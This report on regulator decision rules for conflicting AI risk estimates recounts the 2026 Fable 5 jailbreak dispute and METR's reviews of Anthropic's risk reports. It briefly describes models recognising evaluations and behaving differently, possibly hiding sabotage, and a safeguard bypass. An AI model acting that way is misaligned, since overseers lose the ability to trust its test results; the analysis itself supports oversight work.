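# What a regulator should do when its AI risk estimate differs from the developer's

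## When do two risk figures really conflict?

Companies that build the most capable AI models assess, usually before release, how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI systems. A regulator with the power to block or delay the model may assess the same risk and reach a higher figure, or occasionally a lower one. It then needs a decision rule, which is a settled way to reach one decision from two figures. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used numerical risk limits for decades. The practice is new for AI, and the first difficulty is telling whether two assessments disagree at all.

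### What a risk figure states

A risk figure is a stated probability that a defined harm happens within a defined period, given stated safeguards. Older industries routinely specify these details. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant-year.

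For AI, each part needs a decision. One example of a harm threshold comes from a draft proposal to Congress by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which surfaced in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the threshold was more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Koessler and colleagues observe that a twelve-month period would suit the business cycle but could miss the development of a biological weapon, which can take several years. They also note that the harm may occur anywhere in the world, and that someone must decide which causal chains count. Their example includes harm by malicious users but excludes harm to workers displaced by AI.

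An honest developer and an honest regulator could reach very different estimates because they start from different information. Developers know what the model can do and how customers use it, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues give another reason for a regulator to make its own estimate: a company that needs a low number has an incentive to produce one.

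A difference between the two figures matters for the decision only when they fall on opposite sides of the risk threshold, the probability above which the regulator restricts the model. A restriction is any order that blocks, delays or limits a model's training, internal use or release. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 5,000, the developer estimates the risk at 1 in a million, and the regulator estimates it at 1 in 20,000. The regulator's estimate is fifty times the developer's, but they don't need to resolve the difference because both estimates are below the threshold.

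### Words in place of numbers

In 2026 most developers publish verbal ratings rather than probabilities, so conflicts between two numbers are still mostly hypothetical. Anthropic, for example, uses verbal ratings for the risk of misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". By the following spring Anthropic said the risk had risen, but still rated it "very low". It raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed another part of the same assessment and agreed that the risk was low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

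The August rating is based on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). As the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic divides misalignment into types and treats the risk from each as a product of three terms: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that goes unmitigated. But it describes these terms in words such as "very low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied without first assigning them numbers. A low probability times a low unmitigated share is 1 in 100 if "low" means 1 in 10, but 1 in 10,000 if "low" means 1 in 100.

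*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts either a percentage range or a score such as "moderate" or "critical". The paper finds little research on numerical risk estimates for frontier AI. Companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine company policies that set them. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and outside forecasters already give probabilities for AI-caused harm, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For now, a regulator who wanted to compare figures would usually have to start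 by asking the developer what number a rating such as "moderate" stands for.

### A worked example and its threshold

Where numbers are missing, this report uses the same invented case throughout. In it, a developer estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model will cause a defined catastrophe, while the regulator estimates 1 in 1,000. Both accept that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that restricting the model for a year would forgo $2 billion in benefits.

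Write *p* for the probability, *L* for the loss if the harm occurs and *B* for the benefit lost by restricting. Allowing the model carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Restricting it costs *B* for certain. The regulator should therefore restrict when

*p* × *L* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / *L*.

Here *B* / *L* is $2 billion divided by $10 trillion, which is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. With the developer's risk figure, the expected loss is $100 million a year, far less than the $2 billion, so the model should go ahead. With the regulator's figure, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model should not go ahead.

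The formula simplifies by assuming that a restriction removes the whole risk. If it removed only half, for example because a rival's model filled the gap, the threshold would double to 1 in 2,500. The formula values a catastrophe at its expected cost in dollars, with no extra weight for being irreversible. A regulator may also want a safety margin for error in the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU Code requires developers to include one, but that developers often leave it out. A tenfold margin would lower the threshold to 1 in 50,000, and the developer's figure would still fall below it.

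*L* and *B* are estimates too. With the benefit held at $2 billion, the two probabilities lead to different decisions only if the loss lies between $2 trillion and $200 trillion. Below that range both parties should approve, and above it both should restrict. An apparent disagreement about probability may therefore be about the size of the loss or the benefit, and the benefit is probably harder to estimate. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit justifies a given risk of death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the benefit, including basic scientific advances. Few regulators in any industry seem to have done this calculation systematically, and most copied a threshold from elsewhere.

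### Ruling out a false conflict

Two people who agree completely can still give risk figures a hundredfold apart if they are describing different things. The regulator should check for this before it treats the gap as a disagreement and applies any rule.

The first thing to check is whether both figures describe the same event. A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm above $1 billion is compatible with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm above $10 trillion. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), while Anthropic rated the risk "low". These assessments covered different risks. Anthropic's rating was for models that already existed, whereas Hubinger's figure covered the next decade and reflected his worry about a future superintelligence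 that AI systems might help to build. He had also called the risk from present models low, according to Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*.

Two risk figures can also seem to conflict because one covers a single hazard and the other covers several. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The number more than tripled, but the overall strictness hardly changed, because the three old limits added up to 90 in a million. Anthropic's misalignment assessment covers eight pathways to catastrophe. If each had a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 12,500, and an assessor who quoted the figure for a single pathway would seem to disagree with another who quoted the total.

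Risk figures for different periods are easy to convert to the same period, as long as both sides state theirs. A constant risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is almost exactly 1 in 1,000 over a century.

It is harder to tell whether two figures really conflict when they assume different safeguards. Suppose that a model with no protections carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and that filters and monitoring reduce that risk by 99%. The protected model then carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and both figures are right. The figures don't really conflict if the regulator assumed no safeguards only because nobody described them. But if it assumed none because it expects thieves to steal the model and remove them, it disagrees with the developer about how secure the model's files are.

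Two figures can also differ because one measures total risk and the other measures the risk a model adds. Say the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 99 in 100,000 without the model and 100 in 100,000 with it. A regulator quoting the total says 1 in 1,000, and a developer quoting the increase says 1 in 100,000. The increase is the relevant number for deciding whether to restrict the model, because a restriction cannot remove risk that exists anyway. Koessler and colleagues also generally prefer the increase where AI worsens an existing danger, but they warn that the baseline is contestable, since it might or might not include AI systems already on the market or those that competitors will soon release. If every developer includes its rivals' expected recklessness in the baseline, each can report a small increase while the total climbs. The August *Risk Report* covers both absolute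 and marginal risk, a choice the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The last check is statistical, and the easiest to miss. An assessor is rarely certain of a probability this small and will hold a range of values for it. Suppose the uncertainty is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. The median is then the middle value, while the mean is pulled upwards by the small chance that the risk is much larger. The ratio between them is

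mean / median = exp(*s*² / 2),

where *s* is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. A standard deviation of 0.93 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gives *s* = 0.93 × 2.303 ≈ 2.14, so *s*² / 2 ≈ 2.3, and exp(2.3) ≈ 10. One and the same belief has a median of 1 in 100,000 and a mean of 1 in 10,000. The spread is not extravagant for a subject like this. It amounts to 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of about 34 of the median in either direction.

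The threshold formula uses the mean because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. In the worked case, if a developer reported a median of 1 in 100,000 with this much uncertainty, the mean would still fall below the threshold of 1 in 5,000. With a spread of 1.3 orders of magnitude, the mean would be about 88 times the median, or roughly 1 in 1,130, and the developer's own beliefs would justify restriction. A regulator should therefore ask for the range as well as the point estimate. More uncertainty alone can raise the mean, which fits Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the move to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

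From here on, both figures in the worked case are means, and both describe the added risk of the same event in the same year with the same safeguards. The hundredfold gap between them is therefore a real conflict.

### Two errors and five candidate rules

The regulator can make a false approval, which lets a model go ahead when its true risk is above the threshold, or a false restriction, which holds back a model whose true risk is below it. "True risk" here means the probability that an assessor with all the obtainable evidence would give.

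With these numbers, wrongly approving the model costs about four times as much as wrongly restricting it. If the regulator's figure is correct and the model is approved, society gains $2 billion a year but takes on an expected loss of $10 billion, a net cost of $8 billion. If the developer's figure is correct and the model is restricted, society gives up $2 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, a net cost of $1.9 billion. A larger benefit or a smaller loss would narrow the ratio or reverse it. Both errors are hard to detect afterwards, because a model with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 a year has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without catastrophe, and a model that is never released leaves no record of how safe it would have been.

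A regulator could follow any of five main rules. Under the higher-figure rule, it acts on the larger of the two figures. It could instead combine them, using either a linear pool, which takes a weighted arithmetic average of the two probabilities, or a geometric pool, which averages their logarithms and converts the result back into a probability. It could place the burden of proof on the developer, who would lose if the evidence for its figure fell short of a set standard. It could postpone the decision and call for more evidence, which makes sense when the value of information (how much answering a question first would reduce the expected loss from the decision) exceeds the loss from waiting. Or it could decide on its own figure and allow an appeal, with a standard of review that sets how far the appeal body may substitute its own judgement. In practice, a regulator could use several of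 these rules together.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

All of this assumes that the figures are meaningful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are not. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar past events, deduction from a trusted model of the world, or personal judgement. Human extinction through AI has no similar past events to draw on, and no theory like the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3%,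 and the specialist forecasters' was 0.38%. The upper-quartile expert's estimate was at least 100 times the lower-quartile forecaster's.

They argue that track records cannot settle who is right, because scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart reliably would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They also argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, which a guess does not provide.

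The argument about track records concerns estimates of the risk of extinction over decades. A regulator's estimate for one model in one year is narrower, and parts of it can be tested, such as how often monitoring catches a planted attack. But almost all of the argument still applies. Rejecting a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year at the usual 95% level would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, so a regulator will not learn from experience in time whether its estimate or the developer's was closer to the truth.

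Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have long acted on dangers they could only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. He thinks the components of an AI catastrophe have precedents, and that forecasters can estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Where catastrophe is a real possibility, he favours "maximin", choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty forbids regulation, but it is less useful for deciding about a particular model, because a strict maximin regulator would restrict every model that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, regardless of either party's estimate. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, offers a more practical precedent. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist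 attacks, and he wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, and conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the threshold might require the company to notify its board or the regulator, which could hold a veto, or it might trigger further in-depth tests, perhaps by outsiders. Thresholds would also help set the capability levels at which safeguards become compulsory. As estimates improve, thresholds could have more influence on decisions.

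This seems the right weight to give the numbers for now, but the regulator still needs a rule, because it must either allow or restrict the model once the extra tests are done. Given the stakes in the worked case, allowing the model amounts to treating the risk as below 1 in 5,000, even if nobody states that figure.

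## How were disputes over AI risk settled in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted a released AI model for the first time. Three days earlier its developer, Anthropic, had judged the model safe enough for the public, and officials had no written rule for weighing that judgement against their own. President Trump had issued an executive order on testing advanced models ten days before the restriction, but as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported, the testing was voluntary and the order deliberately avoided licensing. METR and other outside reviewers also disputed the evidence behind Anthropic's risk ratings that year, but they could not block a release.

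These disputes all differed from the worked case, which had one probability on each side of a threshold. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a weakness was. METR and Anthropic agreed about the level of risk but disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown it.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, is the fullest account from the company's side. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The protections mattered because the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

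Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around some of these safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the cyber abilities of other companies' models also worried him. On 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models.

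At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone, including American users.

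### The government's case

PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Bloomberg published the order on 16 June. The government did not publish it. Readers have to piece together the government's reasons from the letter containing the order, anonymous officials' comments to reporters, and testimony to Congress in July.

The central allegation was about the severity of a workaround in Fable 5. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Amazon and five other companies had found that it opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, Anthropic had in effect given the public a system it had called too dangerous for general release. Officials did not need to dispute Anthropic's view of the unprotected model, because their objection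 was to the protections.

One official also gave Axios a reason for acting at once, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This argument has merit, because a short delay forgoes only a few weeks of benefit and permanently lowers the risk if defenders use the time well.

Officials distrusted Anthropic before anyone reported the bypass. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had learned that Anthropic had given a foreign telecommunications company, which they suspected of ties to China, access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the developer cut off that access quickly once the government asked.

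Officials also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen, released the model anyway and then dismissed their concerns. According to Fortune (2026), some told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A developer's willingness to repair its safeguards affects the risk, since attackers keep looking for new ways through, but the two sides give incompatible accounts of how Anthropic responded. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first refused to do anything, while a source close to the company denies that it refused. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

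Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic little to respond to. He relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Gizmodo observed that he did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy's contact with officials, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lawyers disagreed about whether he had the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

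In a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis of the order and the technical evaluation behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, gave a partial answer in July. He told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests AI models. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

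The government claimed to have its own risk assessment, but the public has not been able to check it. Days after the June executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government's case may still be strong, because officials can have intelligence about attackers that they cannot disclose. But outsiders depend mostly on Anthropic for the technical facts.

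### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it mattered much. On the night of the order, it published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor software flaws that security researchers already knew about and other public models could find without any bypass.

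Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it gets one particular kind of blocked answer out of a model, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still suspected that every developer's safeguards were open to narrow jailbreaks, and expected that someone would eventually find universal ones.

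By 30 June Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models more systematically. Three less capable models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones, and that the bypass had worked only on requests within this margin. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic's position in an open letter.

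These tests are good evidence about the behaviour that Amazon reported. If eight other models can do what Fable 5 did, an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can use one of them instead, so the behaviour adds almost no risk. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked, which was the officials' main concern. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

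The company also argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That goes too far, because a narrow bypass is more worrying when the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous. A government could consistently act on one in Fable 5 and ignore a similar one in a weaker model. The argument does hold against a demand for safeguards that nobody can ever bypass. Officials were insisting on such safeguards in mid-June, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, and many AI security experts say that no developer knows how to build them.

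Since both sides thought the unprotected model dangerous, the decision depended on how much of the protection had failed. Take a model whose risk is 1 in 100,000 a year when its safeguards work and 1 in 1,000 when they don't, and keep the threshold of 1 in 5,000 from the worked case. If *q* is the probability that a bypass defeats the safeguards completely, the model's risk is

*q* × 1/1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1/100,000.

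This rises above 1 in 5,000 once *q* exceeds about 19%. With these invented numbers, a regulator that gave the officials' version a one-in-five chance would be right to restrict the model, even though it thought that version was probably wrong. The restriction would no longer be justified if tests pushed the probability below 19%. Neither side published an estimate of *q* or anything like it, although that was what they disagreed about.

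### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The impasse began to ease on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It was unclear at the time what Anthropic had done to satisfy him (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

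The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. This order makes sense if the officials were considering who would use each model. A hundred known organisations, many of them defending important systems, can pose less risk with a lightly protected model than the general public does with a heavily protected one. Approving a model only for some users gave the government an option between blocking it and releasing it to everyone.

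Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to block the reported bypass. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to an independent finding in the dispute, but the public learned of it only from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

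It is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If CAISI supplied the evaluation behind the order, it later came to think well of the same safeguards that the government had found inadequate. CAISI may have learned more in the meantime, or it may have thought the safeguards excellent but still too weak for so capable a model, and outsiders can't tell which without the evaluation.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He said he was acting on his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording allowed the government to argue that the models had been too risky on 12 June, before the new safeguard and Anthropic's promises, while Anthropic could keep saying that the weakness had never justified a shutdown.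 The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of what the bypass could do, but it does not settle whether officials were wrong to restrict the models while they found out.

In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is not neutral, since it represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had sued the government over the order. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so that case produced no ruling on the order.

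The rule in June was roughly that the government acted on its own assessment and the developer then had to satisfy the government. Officials never stated this rule, and other developers had to infer it. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme.

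Anthropic drew a narrower lesson, that developers had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it began drafting a scoring system with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
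- how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

The first two cover the subject of the June dispute. The bypass would score low on both based on Anthropic's evidence, and high based on the officials' account. With a shared scale, the two sides would have known which tests to run. The government still would not have known what to do with the result, because the proposal does not set a score at which a regulator should restrict a model.

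### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's disagreements with Anthropic took longer and were far more open. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR published its opinion of both the risk rating and the reasoning behind it.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed the chance that the model's own misaligned actions would substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR thought the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main objection was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently during it. If Opus 4.6 could do this, good results in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence of alignment than they seemed.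 METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

In May METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, based partly on an internal survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR saw a gap in the wider argument too, because AI could speed up AI research dangerously before it could automate the work completely.

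METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model was incapable of research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of those fields.

METR was drawing a conclusion about ability, which shows itself soon enough for a few uneventful months to be useful evidence, even though they cannot rule out a small yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose there were a 90% chance that someone would report a model's ability to automate a whole field of research within three months, if it had that ability. Three months without a report would then cut the odds that the model has it to a tenth of what they were. This reasoning works less well for sabotage, because a model capable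 of sabotage might also be able to hide it. In March METR had nevertheless used the same kind of evidence, writing that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A regulator deciding before release has no such record to consult. If one had asked in February whether Anthropic's report established that the risk of automated research was very low, METR's review suggests that the right answer was no. If the regulator had restricted Opus 4.6 for that reason, and METR's later view of the risk is correct, it would have made a false restriction. A weak argument for a low rating leaves the risk uncertain but is not in itself evidence that the risk is high. The regulator would need to know whether better evidence was available, and METR's own evaluations show that testing the model directly could provide some.

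Both of METR's reviews led to changes in Anthropic's documents. After the first, Anthropic sent METR a revised sabotage report, dated 3 March. After the second, METR expected the public Risk Report to change as well. Each time, METR wrote a follow-up review of the revisions but advised readers to rely on the original review, which assessed Anthropic's report before the revisions. METR also recommended larger and better-framed surveys and closer study of evaluation awareness. Neither original review called for a higher rating or a restriction.

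### The Mythos 5.1 determination

Later in the year, outside researchers who lacked METR's access used published evidence to examine a different judgement. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. The researchers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed this threshold, but they too thought the conclusion was based on too little evidence.

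Anthropic's chemical and biological evidence relied mostly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. One automated test compared the model with people on a biological design task, but the researchers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. A larger computing budget might have raised the model's score, so the test could have understated its ability. The researchers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of this evidence, even though it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour.

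The reviewers published their review after the release and had no part in the decision. They could only urge Anthropic to consult more experts, test the model with more computing power and bring in independent assessors for future models. A regulator should also give their agreement less weight than METR's, because someone who sees only what a developer publishes can find flaws in the argument but is unlikely to discover evidence that the developer left out.

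### What happens if a reviewer disagrees?

METR eventually accepted both of the ratings it reviewed. If it had rejected one, the decision would still have been Anthropic's. The company sets out its arrangements in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The version described here took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and says it wants outside reviewers' judgements to carry significant weight. It calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

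The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic considers able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. METR's reviews seem to have gone beyond this minimum, because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automated research. The first condition is weak because it depends on Anthropic's own assessment of research automation, and METR had just found the evidence for such an assessment inadequate.

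Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with the power to appoint Anthropic directors, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, no financial interest in the company, and reasons to be candid. The last requirement rules out a firm whose income comes entirely from AI developers. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

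These are fairly strong protections for a reviewer's independence, but the timing weakens them. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and the plans that follow from it. The report then goes to the board and the trust, and within a week after that to the external reviewer. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's comments within 30 days, by which time the company may already have acted. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, called the reports a gain in transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

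The policy also does not require Anthropic to change a rating or hold back a model when a reviewer objects. A reviewer who thought a risk was ten times higher than Anthropic estimated could say so publicly, but the chief executive and the scaling officer would still decide whether to go ahead with the model.

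## Should the regulator act on the higher figure?

Under the higher-figure rule, the regulator restricts the model if the larger of the two risk figures is above the threshold. In the worked case, the larger figure is the regulator's own, 1 in 1,000 a year, and the threshold is 1 in 5,000, so the regulator restricts the model. The rule is easy to apply, and officials don't have to decide which side is more believable.

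Developers usually want to release their models, so their risk estimate will usually be lower than the regulator's, and a regulator that follows the rule of acting on the higher figure will then use its own. The rule makes a difference when the developer's estimate is higher, perhaps because its engineers found a weakness that the regulator's tests missed. If the regulator estimated the risk at 1 in 20,000 and the developer at 1 in 1,000, the regulator would have to restrict a model that it thought safe enough.

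### The case for caution

The best argument for the rule is that a false approval costs much more than a false restriction. In the worked case, a false approval costs $8 billion a year, against $1.9 billion for a false restriction. Unlike a catastrophe, a needless restriction is also reversible. Lutnick lifted his block on Fable 5 after 18 days.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss strengthens the case for precaution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, cites work by the economists Weitzman and by Gollier, Jullien and Treich for the view that deep uncertainty about catastrophes justifies aggressive precaution, because standard expected-value calculations fail. If the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows, a few extreme possibilities dominate the calculation and the expected loss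 has no stable value.

In the worked case, as with the Fable 5 bypass, an observer needs only 19% confidence in the regulator's higher figure to agree with the restriction. That percentage depends on how far the regulator's figure lies above the threshold. If the regulator had estimated 1 in 4,000 instead, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion, so a false approval would cost only $0.5 billion. The observer would then need more than 1.9 / (1.9 + 0.5), or 79%, confidence in the regulator's figure. The higher-figure rule requires a restriction in both cases.

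### Worst cases and regrets

Economists have a formal version of this caution. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theory of choice for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Such a person lists every probability that they take seriously, works out the expected result of each option under each probability, and notes the worst. They then choose the option whose worst expected result is best, a procedure known as maxmin expected utility. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

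min over *P* in *C* of E*P*[*u*(*f*)],

where *C* is the set of probabilities, *u* measures how good an outcome is, and E*P* is the expected value under *P*. The table applies this to the worked case, with restriction as the zero point.

| | Developer's figure correct | Regulator's figure correct | Worst expected result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +$1.9 billion | −$8 billion | −$8 billion | $8 billion |
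| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.9 billion |

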